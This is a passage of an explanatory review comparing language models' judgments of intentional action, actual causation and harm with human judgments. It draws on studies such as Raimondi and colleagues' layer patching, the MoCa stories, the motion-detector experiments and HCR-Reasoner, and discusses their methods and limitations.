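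Reporting a colleague for fraud foreseeably harms him, so the story resembles the harmful chairman case in this respect. But the question was about what Dr Bauer wanted, and someone can deny that he wanted to harm his colleague while accepting that he did so intentionally. The result does make it less plausible that the chairman verdicts arise because chat models readily read bad motives into any harmful act. It fits better with the idea that models attribute worse states of mind to people who act badly and better ones to people who act well. That is still a guess, because nobody has asked the same models the same question about both stories.

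### Base models and fine-tuned models

Chat models have been through both stages of training, so we can't tell from their verdicts alone where the asymmetry comes from. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions in three freely downloadable families: Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mistral and Google's Gemma.

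The 80 scenarios came from earlier work by Ngo and colleagues. Half have a harmful side effect and half a helpful one. In one harmful scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring at all. The model then rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths. The model isn't asked about blame, so a blame rating can't influence its answer about intention.

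Each model produced 283 outputs per scenario, one for each person in the study by Ngo and colleagues. The temperature varied randomly between 0.85 and 1.15. Raimondi and colleagues measured the side-effect effect as the mean rating for harmful side effects minus the mean rating for helpful ones. The human figures in the table come from a separate experiment by Zucchelli and colleagues, in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 scenarios.

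| | Base: harmful | Base: helpful | Base: difference | Fine-tuned: harmful | Fine-tuned: helpful | Fine-tuned: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
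| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

People gave harmful side effects a mean of 7.62 and helpful ones 4.47, a difference of 3.15. (The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of adjustable settings.)

The difference was close to zero in the base models and larger after fine-tuning in all six. Of the fine-tuned models, only the two larger Gemma models clearly exceeded the difference found in people, although Raimondi and colleagues say that models often amplify human biases. The smallest Gemma was about level with people, and the Llama and Mistral models showed roughly half the human difference. Raimondi and colleagues also suggest that the difference grows with model size, which is true of the three Gemma models, but the larger Llama showed a slightly smaller difference than the smaller one.

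The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B all rated helpful side effects above 6, on the "intentional" side of the scale, while people averaged 4.47. Llama and Mistral show a smaller effect than people because they rate help as more intentional than people do, even though they also rate harm slightly higher. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1, however, never called the chairman's help intentional. The two studies used different models and stories, and one used a rating scale while the other asked a yes-or-no question, so any of these could explain the difference.

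### Does the base model lack the asymmetry, or just the rating scale?

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the asymmetry. But base models may simply be bad at answering on a scale from 0 to 10. A model that gave numbers at random would show no side-effect effect, even if its training text strongly associated "intentionally" with harm.

The published figures are compatible with near-random ratings. If a model picked a whole number from 0 to 10 at random for each of 40 scenarios, its mean would be around 5 and would typically vary by about 0.5 from one run to the next. The means of the three mid-sized base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) lay between 3.55 and 5.59, and varied by about 0.6. This is only suggestive, because the fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B's ratings of helpful side effects varied just as much. Still, a near-zero difference between a base model's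 ratings of harmful and helpful side effects is weak evidence about how that model uses the word "intentional".

It would help to have the base model also rate control questions, such as whether Bill intentionally released the gadget, which he plainly did, and whether a man who trips on a stair intentionally breaks a vase he falls against, which he plainly doesn't. If the ratings were far apart on these questions but the same for harmful and helpful side effects, that would be evidence that the model doesn't treat the two kinds of side effect differently. If the ratings were the same everywhere, the problem would be the scale. Researchers could also give the base model several worked examples first, to make the expected form of the answer clear, or skip the scale and compare the probabilities it assigns to "intentionally" and "unintentionally" in a sentence about the outcome. Raimondi and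 colleagues used a single prompt format throughout, to keep the conditions comparable, and report no controls of this kind.

They also suggest that the training text of the base models probably reflects the human asymmetry, and that fine-tuning amplifies this latent tendency by rewarding consistent, evaluative answers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that fine-tuning introduces the effect. An asymmetry introduced by fine-tuning would come from the preferences of developers and raters. If fine-tuning only amplifies it, it comes from ordinary writing, and a better way of questioning the base model should reveal it.

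### Layer patching

Raimondi and colleagues next looked inside the models. These models process text in a stack of layers. Each piece of the text has a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and modifies in turn. The model converts the final activations into probabilities for the next word. A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same number of layers and lists of the same length, so activations from one can be inserted into the other.

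Raimondi and colleagues first compared average activations for harmful and helpful scenarios at the point where the model is about to answer. The differences were small throughout the base models. In the fine-tuned models they were larger and concentrated in the middle and later layers, which the researchers take to be where the model encodes the asymmetry. But any model that gives different ratings will show some difference in its later layers, because its activations must differ by the end for it to write "9" for harm and "6" for help, wherever it worked out the answer.

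Layer patching goes further, because it intervenes in the computation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a scenario through the base model and save its activations at one layer.
2. Run the same scenario through the fine-tuned model, and at that layer overwrite its activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model continue from there, and record the rating.
4. Do this for all 80 scenarios and subtract the mean rating for helpful side effects from the mean for harmful ones.
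5. Repeat the whole procedure for each layer in turn.

Patching the most effective layer reduced the difference from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that a specific set of layers is responsible for the effect and that patching one critical layer removes it.

### How much does the patch remove?

In the published algorithm, patching one layer discards everything the fine-tuned model computed up to that point, because the base model's activations go straight into the remaining fine-tuned layers. If the researchers patch layer 11, the base model does the computation up to layer 11 and the fine-tuned model does the rest. If they patch the last layer, almost nothing of the fine-tuned model is left, so the difference has to fall to roughly what it was in the base model. Since the base models showed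 hardly any effect to begin with, a small difference at some layer was to be expected.

The position of the layer is more informative. To test the patched models on other tasks, the researchers chose fairly central layers where the difference was low: layer 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. If patching it at layer 11 removes most of the asymmetry, then the roughly twenty fine-tuned layers after it can't produce much of the asymmetry from the base model's activations. So something that fine-tuning changed in the first third of the model must matter, which is hard to reconcile with an effect located in the middle and later layers.

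A difference of zero is also ambiguous. The patched model may still judge intention sensibly but no longer treat harm and help differently. Or its later layers may be unable to use another model's activations properly, so that it gives similar ratings to everything. A model that always answered 5, for example, would have a difference of exactly 0.00. The mean ratings for harm and help after patching would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only the difference between the two means, and for each model it highlights the layer where that difference was smallest.

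Raimondi and colleagues used four standard tests to check whether patching damages the models' general abilities. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in Llama, 0.2 in Mistral and 1.5 in Gemma, and they describe the intervention as surgical. However, larger changes on individual tests partly cancel out in these averages. Mistral's accuracy fell by 9.8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, and rose by 5.9 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

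On MMLU, fine-tuning had raised the scores of Llama and Gemma and lowered Mistral's. Patching moved Llama and Gemma about four fifths of the way back to their base scores, and Mistral almost the whole way. The TruthfulQA results are less clear, since Mistral lost about three quarters of what it had gained from fine-tuning but Llama lost very little. Overall, the patch seems to undo much of the fine-tuning, removing the side-effect effect along with other changes. None of the four tests involves judging what a character in a story knew, wanted or did on purpose, and damage to that ability would matter most for interpreting the result.

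Other work on the inside of models has included more checks of this kind. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) searched 14 models for components that affect their moral answers, and treated finding them as only the first step. It also used comparison sentences that call for a normative judgment but have hardly any moral content. On a scale of moral content from 0 to 3, annotators rated these sentences 0.2 and the moral sentences 2.8. Such sentences can help show whether a component matters for morality in particular or for evaluation more broadly. A similar control for side effects would use outcomes that are good or bad, but not morally so. For example, a plan might foreseeably make the agent's own garden uglier or prettier.

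Wu and Shi used a different safeguard when they measured how strongly a Gemma model internally represented Dr Bauer's motives. They added a sentence saying that he wanted to harm his colleague, and both the internal measure and the model's rating rose sharply, which showed that their method could detect the motive when it was present. The same check would work for the patched models. A model that could still judge intention should give a rating near 10 if the story said that Bill released the gadget in order to kill babies. The same middling rating as before would mean that the patch had removed the model's ability to judge intention along with the asymmetry.

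Even a patch that passed this test might not be an improvement. Raimondi and colleagues call the asymmetry a bias and patching a way to mitigate it, which assumes that the right concept of intentional action is morally neutral. If moral evaluation is part of the ordinary concept, patching removes part of what "intentionally" means and leaves the model further from how most people use the word.

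## How do models pick out the cause of an outcome?

Moral evaluation affects people's judgments about causes as well as about intentions. People are more likely to say that someone caused a bad outcome if that person broke a rule in the process, even when somebody else contributed just as much. The effect reverses in some situations, which makes it a demanding test for language models.

### Why a counterfactual test is not enough

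The simplest test for a cause is the counterfactual test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test is too broad. Suppose someone drops a lit match in a forest and starts a fire. The fire would not have happened without the match, but it also would not have happened without oxygen in the air, or if the trees had never been planted. People would not ordinarily say that the oxygen or the planting caused the fire.

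The test also misses some causes. In the example of Ana and Ben's flat, if either heater is enough to blow the fuse and both come on at the same moment, the fuse would have blown without Ana's and also without Ben's, so by this test neither caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, called preemption, Ana's heater blows the fuse and Ben switches his on a minute later. The test misses Ana's heater as the cause because, without it, Ben's would have blown the fuse.

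Formal theories of actual causation, which is causation in a particular case, try to repair this. On the Halpern-Pearl definition, as *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) explains, passing the counterfactual test is sufficient for being a cause but not necessary. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, give a version with three conditions:

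1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If certain other facts stayed as they actually were and the event had been different, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

In the preemption case, the definition counts Ana's heater as the cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Ben's heater did not blow the fuse, the fuse would have survived without Ana's heater. In the overdetermined case, no such fact singles out either heater, and the definition counts the two together as the cause.

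This solves the problem of missing causes but not the problem of too many causes, since the match and the oxygen both satisfy the definition. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* also points out that people can judge two cases differently even when the cases have the same causal structure. Something besides structure must therefore help people pick out the cause, and the leading candidate is how normal each event was.

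### How people choose among causes

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, distinguish statistical norms, which concern what usually happens, from prescriptive norms, which concern what ought to happen. A sunny winter in Oregon violates a statistical norm. Oxygen is a poor candidate for the cause of a fire because it is nearly always present. If matches were struck regularly and a fire broke out only on the rare occasions when oxygen was present, people should be more willing to call the oxygen a cause.

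The best-known example of a prescriptive norm involves a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, although both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write a message. Participants tend to say the professor caused the problem. They are significantly less inclined to say so when the story allows professors to take pens too.

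Prescriptive norms affect people's causal judgments independently of how usual an act is. Roxborough and Cumby told participants that the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, and that the professors were not allowed to but always did. The professor's act was now the usual one, but people still tended to say that he, not the assistant, caused the problem. In another study, which used stories about abortion and euthanasia, people with opposing moral views gave opposing causal judgments.

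Icard and colleagues describe four patterns, using a motion detector as one example. Suzy and Billy enter a room together and the detector goes off. In some versions, the boss has told Billy to stay away.

- **Abnormal inflation:** if the detector needs two people to set it off, people rate Billy as more of a cause when he was not supposed to be there.
- **Supersession:** in the same version, people rate Suzy as less of a cause when Billy was not supposed to be there.
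- **No supersession when either was enough:** if one person would have set off the detector, Billy's disobedience makes no difference to Suzy's rating.
- **Abnormal deflation:** in cases where either event was enough, people rate an abnormal event as less of a cause than a normal one.

Earlier studies had found the first three. Icard and colleagues predicted the fourth from their theory and then confirmed it in two experiments.

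Their explanation is that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and are more likely to imagine a norm being kept when it was broken. If Billy broke a rule by being there, they imagine him staying away. If the detector needs two people, it stays silent in this imagined case, so his presence seems important. If one person is enough, Suzy still sets it off, so his presence seems unimportant.

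The idea can be written as a short calculation. Suppose that someone judging event $C$ imagines it happening with probability $p_C$, which is high for normal events and low for abnormal ones. She then asks whether $C$ would have been enough for the outcome, given that the other event, $A$, happens with probability $p_A$. The rest of the time she imagines $C$ absent, leaves everything else as it was, and asks whether the outcome would have disappeared. The causal strength of $C$ is how often the answer is yes:

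$$\text{both needed: } (1-p_C) + p_C\,p_A \qquad\qquad \text{either enough: } p_C$$

If $p_A$ is 0.5, making $C$ abnormal by lowering $p_C$ from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the strength of $C$ from 0.55 to 0.95 when both events were needed, and reduces it from 0.9 to 0.1 when either was enough. Supersession also follows, because lowering $p_A$ reduces the strength of $C$ in the first formula, and $p_A$ does not appear in the second.

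The first formula also implies that the abnormality of one event matters more when the other event is abnormal too. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) found robust evidence of an interaction of this sort in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*. They tested moral norms with 1,000 participants and norms about how machines should function with 3,000.

As with the side-effect effect, a rival explanation is that people's wish to blame someone shapes their judgments. This fits inflation but not deflation, since people should want to blame Billy just as much when Suzy alone would have set off the detector. However, *Following the FAD* argues that everyday causal statements are partly about responsibility. It presents evidence that, in variations on a simple scenario, ordinary judgments depart from three formal theories, two of which take normality into account.

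### The MoCa stories

For the causal part of MoCa, Nie and colleagues took 144 stories from 20 cognitive science papers. In one, a merry-go-round horse can support only one child. Suzy is already on it, Billy climbs on although he is not allowed to, and the horse breaks under their weight. When asked whether Billy caused it to break, people tend to say yes. The 25 human answers per story gave a clear "yes" for 48 stories, a clear "no" for 50, and a nearly even split for 46.

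Two experts labelled the stories for six factors:

- causal structure (every event was needed, or any one was enough)
- event normality (the event was normal or abnormal)
- norm type (prescriptive or statistical)
- agent awareness (the agent knew or did not know that the act broke a norm)
- action or omission
- time (the event came early, late or at the same time as another)

The table gives results for the larger models and a few small ones, all accessed in 2023. Agreement is the share of stories that a model put in the same category (yes, no or ambiguous) as people did. Separation leaves out the ambiguous stories. It is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a randomly chosen "yes" story than to a randomly chosen "no" story, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

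| Model | Agreement with people | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.1% | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 41.3% | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 37.8% | 0.61 |
| GPT-3 curie | 36.8% | 0.51 |
| Claude v1 | 36.1% | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.4% | 0.51 |
| Alpaca-7B | 32.3% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 31.2% | 0.47 |

These scores are low, since a program that answered "no" to every story would agree with people on 50 of the 144, or 35%. The margins of error are about six percentage points, so only GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 did reliably better than that program. Nie and colleagues conclude that larger models and training on human preferences improve agreement. The causal stories provide little evidence for this, because GPT-3.5-turbo had that training and still scored 35.4% on them.

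The scoring also meant that GPT-4 could match people on an evenly split story only by answering "not sure", so a chat model that always chose yes or no could agree with people on at most 98 stories, or 68%. But GPT-4's separation of 0.61 shows that it often disagreed with people on the clear stories too.

Nie and colleagues checked whether models had misread the stories. For each of four models, they took ten causal stories on which the model disagreed with people and asked it to explain its answers. GPT-3 curie's explanations contradicted the facts of the story in eight cases, Claude v1's and GPT-3.5-turbo's in two each, and GPT-4's in none. The samples are very small, and a model can write an accurate explanation after reaching its verdict in some other way, but misreading seems unlikely to explain GPT-4's disagreements.

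### Which factors the models weighted differently

An abnormal event made people about 25 percentage points more likely, on average, to answer "yes". The effect was stronger for text-davinci-003 than for people or any other model. GPT-3 babbage, GPT-3 curie and Alpaca-7B showed no tendency to favour abnormal events. Nie and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to identify the norm a story describes and then the event that violated it.

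The effect of norm type varied between models. People leaned towards "yes" in stories with prescriptive norms, and so did GPT-4, Claude v1, text-davinci-002, GPT-3 curie and Alpaca-7B. But text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo leaned strongly towards "yes" in stories with statistical norms. Text-davinci-003 is text-davinci-002 with further training on human preferences, which may have reversed the tendency. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude v1 also had training of that kind and still leaned the same way as people.

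Curie and Alpaca matched people's preference for prescriptive norms even though they scored close to chance on the clear stories. Matching people on the weight of one factor is therefore poor evidence that a model judges causes as people do.

The norm-type weight is also hard to interpret. It compares stories with prescriptive norms to stories with statistical norms, whether or not anyone in them broke the norm. A model might answer "yes" more often in stories with statistical norms for reasons unrelated to norm violation. To test whether a broken rule counts for more than an unusual event, researchers would have to measure the effect of abnormality separately in each group of stories and compare the two effects.

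The abnormality weight is an average over two causal structures. Abnormality raises people's causal judgments in one structure and lowers them in the other, an effect called deflation. A model could therefore match the human average of 25 points without showing any deflation.

### Recognising a factor without giving it the human weight

Nie and colleagues also tested whether a model could identify the causal factors in 497 excerpts from the stories. Text-davinci-002 labelled 85.5% of the excerpts correctly, though it had agreed with people on only 37.8% of the causal verdicts. Nie and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the factors that matter to people even when the models' judgments differ from people's.

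The labelling task was much easier than judging a story, because human annotators had already found the relevant passage. The researchers told the model which factor to look for and gave it worked examples, such as one stating that "A and B" must both happen for an outcome and is therefore conjunctive. The model only had to choose between the possible labels. Always choosing the most common label for each factor would have been correct 68.2% of the time, and the advantage over that baseline varied a great deal:

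| Factor | text-davinci-002 | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Norm type | 97.3% | 76.1% |
| Agent awareness | 97.2% | 53.5% |
| Action or omission | 88.0% | 71.4% |
| Time | 81.5% | 86.6% |
| Event normality | 80.0% | 50.6% |
| Causal structure | 74.7% | 67.3% |

The model scored only seven points above the baseline on causal structure, which determines whether abnormality should raise or lower a rating. So the high overall figure doesn't show that the model understood the stories well enough to reproduce the human pattern.

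The comparison across models is weaker still, because the labelling result comes from text-davinci-002, while text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo had the most unusual weights for norm type. GPT-4 did not do the labelling task. Even within a single model, labelling a passage "prescriptive norm" doesn't imply judging that breaking a rule makes someone more of a cause. A person can see that Billy broke a rule and think this irrelevant to what broke the horse. At most, the result suggests that text-davinci-002 did not disagree with people merely because it failed to recognise norms. It doesn't show that the model's verdicts conflicted with a rule it stated, because nobody asked it to state one.

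A better test would give one model the whole story and ask it to identify the factors in one conversation and give a verdict in another. Researchers could then calculate factor weights from the model's own labels and see whether its verdicts depend on the factors it recognised.

### When either person was enough

Almeida and colleagues tested the two causal structures separately. They gave the stories from Icard and colleagues' first experiment to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the same 2023 models that they had tested on the chairman cases. In each of the four scenarios, including the motion detector, one person either broke a rule or did not, and the outcome either required both people or needed only one. Each model gave 100 responses across the resulting 16 versions, or only about six per version.

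When both people were needed to produce the outcome, all four models rated a person as more of a cause if that person broke the rule, as people do, although the confidence interval for Claude 2.1 included zero. The models differed when either person alone was enough. The table shows how much breaking the rule changed the rating, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows how closely each model's average ratings followed people's across the 16 versions.

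| Model | Effect of rule-breaking when either was enough | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.20 (0.58 to 1.82) | 0.68 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 (0.08 to 1.35) | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 | −0.33 (−0.91 to 0.26) | 0.40 |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.48 (−1.44 to 0.19) | −0.01 |

GPT-4 and Gemini Pro raised the rule-breaker's rating in cases where people lower it. Almeida and colleagues say that Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 lowered it, as people do, but the confidence interval for each model's effect includes zero. The effect of rule-breaking on these two models' ratings did reliably depend on the causal structure.

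GPT-4's answers nevertheless had the highest correlation with people's, and the only one that differed reliably from zero. Claude 2.1 tended in the same direction as people on deflation, but its answers didn't correlate with theirs. The correlation also reflects differences between the four scenarios, so a model's answers can correlate with people's even if it shows the reverse effect in half of the versions.

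GPT-4's inflation was larger when both people were needed, so it did not ignore causal structure. Its pattern resembles what the blame explanation predicts for people, which is that a broken rule counts against the agent in every structure. Almeida and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be more inclined than people to moralise causation, or less sensitive to structure. We can't tell from the ratings which is right. It would help to ask the models what would have happened if Billy had stayed away, since a model that answers correctly has at least understood the structure.

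The models' ratings also varied less than people's. GPT-4 gave a 4 whenever nobody had broken a rule, whatever the causal structure. People's ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points in each of the four main conditions.

### Giving a model the theory

Zhang and colleagues designed HCR-Reasoner to bring models' causal judgments closer to people's by supplying the missing principles. The model first lists the events in a story, whether each occurred, and in what order. It then records whether each event was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it was an actual cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, whether it broke a norm, and whether someone intended it. Finally, a fixed set of rules turns these labels into a "yes" or "no". For example, if several events were jointly needed for the outcome, an event that broke a norm or was intentional gets a "yes".

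They first used 187 stories from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tests for language models. The stories come from a larger collection to which Nie and colleagues had submitted an earlier version of their dataset, so the two sets probably overlap. On the 141 questions about causation, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 74.6%, and GPT-4o's from 54.9% to 70.5%. Four other models gained between 3 and 6 points. On all 187 questions, including the 46 about intention, GPT-4 reached 75.5%, while the average person scored 69.6%.

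The correct answer is whatever most participants said, so a person in a minority of 49% counts as wrong. GPT-4's score above the human average therefore means that it matches the majority's answer more often than a typical person does, not that it is a better judge of causes.

Zhang and colleagues then built a larger set of 1,093 stories, including 930 that GPT-4o produced by rewriting existing ones. They compared direct answers with answers at two stages of the method. At the first stage (middle column), the model listed the events and their factors and then gave its own verdict. The second stage (last column) added the fixed rules.

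| Model | Direct answer | With factors listed | With rules added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2% | 60.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
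| QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 56.1% | 67.2% |

This comes closer than MoCa's labelling task to showing that models recognise factors without using them as people do, because the same model both identifies the factors and judges the cause in whole stories. Listing the factors hardly helped GPT-4, GPT-4o or Gemini, and Claude did slightly worse. The rules then added between 4 and 10 points. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length before answering, had the lowest direct scores and gained most from the rules. But for the two Qwen2.5 models, listing the factors accounted for nearly all the improvement.

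The test is biased towards the rules, though. Zhang and colleagues checked every rewritten story by confirming that their algorithm gave the official answer when it had the correct labels. A model that applied different but equally human principles would lose points wherever those principles and the algorithm gave different answers. The BIG-Bench results are better evidence because the answers come from human experiments. However, the researchers had also annotated many of those stories by hand, so their rules may fit them better than they would fit new stories.

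GPT-4 still got more than a quarter of the whole set wrong. The same check shows that most of these errors must have come from what it extracted from the stories, because correct labels lead to the official answer on every rewritten story. Labelling whole stories is evidently harder than labelling excerpts that a person has picked out.

The rules also conflict with the human findings when two events happen at the same time and either would have been enough to produce the outcome. In these cases, the algorithm compares how responsible each event was, based on norms and intentions, and counts an event as a cause only if it has the highest responsibility. Suppose Billy enters the room against orders and Suzy is allowed in. If the model assigns Billy more responsibility, the algorithm counts him as a cause but not Suzy. People rate Billy as less of a cause when he breaks the rule, and his disobedience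 doesn't change their rating of Suzy. A method can therefore predict most majority verdicts even if one of its principles reverses the effect that breaking a rule has on people's judgments in these cases.

### Tests of newer models

No published study appears to have tested the leading models of 2026 on the motion-detector stories or the MoCa stories. The closest is Dettki, Wu and Rehder's *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), which compared more than 20 models with people on 11 causal tasks. Like the motion-detector stories, the tasks involved two possible causes of one effect, but the models and people judged probabilities instead of choosing which event was the cause.

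Most of the models reasoned in a more rule-like way than people, who seemed to allow for other causes that the task did not mention. A model that reasons this way might be better than GPT-4 was in 2023 at tracking whether it took one person or two to set off the detector. It might also ignore whether Billy had permission to be there, and so show neither inflation nor deflation. Testing this would take only the four versions of the story and a question about Billy.

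## Which features of a harmful act change a model's judgment?

Whether anyone suffered harm, whether the agent harmed that person and whether the act was permissible are separate questions, and a verdict on permissibility doesn't settle the other two. A person can cause a bad outcome without harming anybody. When lightning injures a hiker, she suffers harm although no agent harmed her. A boxer who breaks his opponent's nose in a fair match harms him, but most people would call the punch permissible. A poisoner whose intended victim never drinks the tea does something impermissible but harms no one.

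In most of the studies below, researchers asked models whether an act was permissible or what someone should do. No study included a question about whether a character suffered harm or whether the agent harmed him. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They asked 80 people how good or bad the outcomes in their stories were, but didn't ask the models. The results therefore show how models judge harmful acts, and only indirectly what models count as harm.

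### Two accounts of harm

On the philosophical account of harm known as the comparative account, an act harms someone if it leaves that person worse off than they would have been without the act, regardless of the agent's state of mind.

On the dyadic account, which comes from the social psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators, people understand harm through a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient. (The "patient" is whoever is on the receiving end.) Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes the resulting judgment of wrongness as

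$$\text{wrongness} \propto f(\text{intentionality} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{causality})$$

where all three quantities are as the judge perceives them. If the patient can't suffer at all, the product is zero, which would explain why people don't think it wrong to smash a rock. Varshney describes the multiplication as a placeholder, but taken literally it makes a testable prediction. With causality at 1, raising intentionality from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 to the product if vulnerability is 1, but only 0.3 if vulnerability is 0.5. Intention should therefore matter more when the victim is more vulnerable. A researcher could have a model rate the three ingredients in separate conversations and check whether their product predicts its verdicts.

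The two accounts disagree about accidents. Suppose Lena's bicycle brakes fail without warning, and she runs into Tom and breaks his arm. Tom would have been fine if she had not hit him, so on the comparative account she harmed him. On the dyadic account this is at best a poor example of harm, because Lena did not intend to hurt him.

The simple comparative account and the dyadic account also disagree if Lena breaks Tom's arm on purpose while a second attacker is waiting round the corner to do the same. Tom ends up no worse off than he would have been without Lena, so on the comparative account she did not harm him. On the dyadic account she clearly did. This is the preemption problem again, and a defender of the comparative account can borrow the solution used in the Halpern-Pearl definition, which is to hold fixed the fact that the second attacker never struck.

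Researchers could find out which rule a model's verdicts follow more closely by asking it "Did Lena harm Tom?" about both stories and about versions without the brake failure or the second attacker. Asking only whether Lena acted permissibly wouldn't reveal the rule, because someone who accepts the comparative account can still condemn a deliberate attack that made no difference in the end.

### The moral stories in MoCa

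MoCa, whose causal stories appeared above, also has 62 moral stories taken from four papers. In one, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that will kill him and everyone else in a building, and someone can save the others by killing him first. The question is whether killing him is permissible.

People split nearly evenly on 29 of these 62 stories, gave a clear "yes" to 23, and gave a clear "no" to 10. GPT-4 put 41.9% of the stories in the same category as people did. This was the highest score of any model that Nie and colleagues tested, but always answering "not sure" would have scored higher, at 47%. GPT-4 was still fairly good at telling the clear "yes" stories from the clear "no" stories, with a separation of 0.74, compared with 0.61 on the causal stories.

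Agreement with people also depended on the prompt. Nie and colleagues searched automatically for a better prompt for text-davinci-002, and the best one began "James is a consequentialist" (someone who judges acts by their results). It raised agreement from 32.3% to 40.4%, but the model became no better than guessing at telling apart the cases that people find clear, with separation falling from 0.67 to 0.46. People don't judge these stories by consequences alone. In one story, they overwhelmingly rejected killing five children in an orphanage to save hundreds of others.

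### Harm as a means and as a side effect

Many people think harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Killing the teenager is a means, because his death saves the others. If someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and it kills one worker on a side track, that death is a side effect, because the five would have survived even if the side track had been empty.

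On the MoCa stories, people judged harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, but no model's judgments clearly differed in this way. The models may not have recognised the distinction. In Nie and colleagues' labelling task, text-davinci-002 correctly identified the harm as a means or a side effect 57.9% of the time, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 62.5%. It did much better on the other moral factors. GPT-4 did not do this task, so its result may have another explanation.

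Fränken and colleagues tested the distinction with more tightly controlled stories. They drew causal diagrams for eight conditions, which varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable or inevitable, and whether it involved an act or an omission. GPT-4 then filled in the details to produce 400 stories from 50 scenarios. In one scenario, Noor, an architect, can renovate a park, which would temporarily deprive residents of it. In the avoidable version, the residents keep their park if she does nothing, while in the inevitable version they lose it anyway because of a city mandate. In the omission versions, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor fails to stop it.

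The main experiment used ten scenarios with mild harms, because severe harm can hide the effects of other factors. A hundred people rated how permissible the agent's conduct was and whether the agent intended the harm. The table gives the estimated effect of each factor on people's ratings, with 95% credible intervals.

| Factor | Effect on permissibility | Effect on intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means, not side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
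| Avoidable, not inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Act, not omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

GPT-4 judged each of the same stories 20 times and Claude 2.1 judged each five times, both at a temperature of 1. Like people, both models rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means to an end. Their ratings also correlated with people's across stories, but less so for intention, where the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating.

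This seems to contradict MoCa. Both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so a change in the model can't explain the difference. MoCa may have had too few stories to detect a small effect. It compared stories that differed in many other ways and took one answer from GPT-4 for each. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 responded to the wording of Fränken and colleagues' means stories rather than to their causal structure, since the published examples contain the phrase "as a means to".

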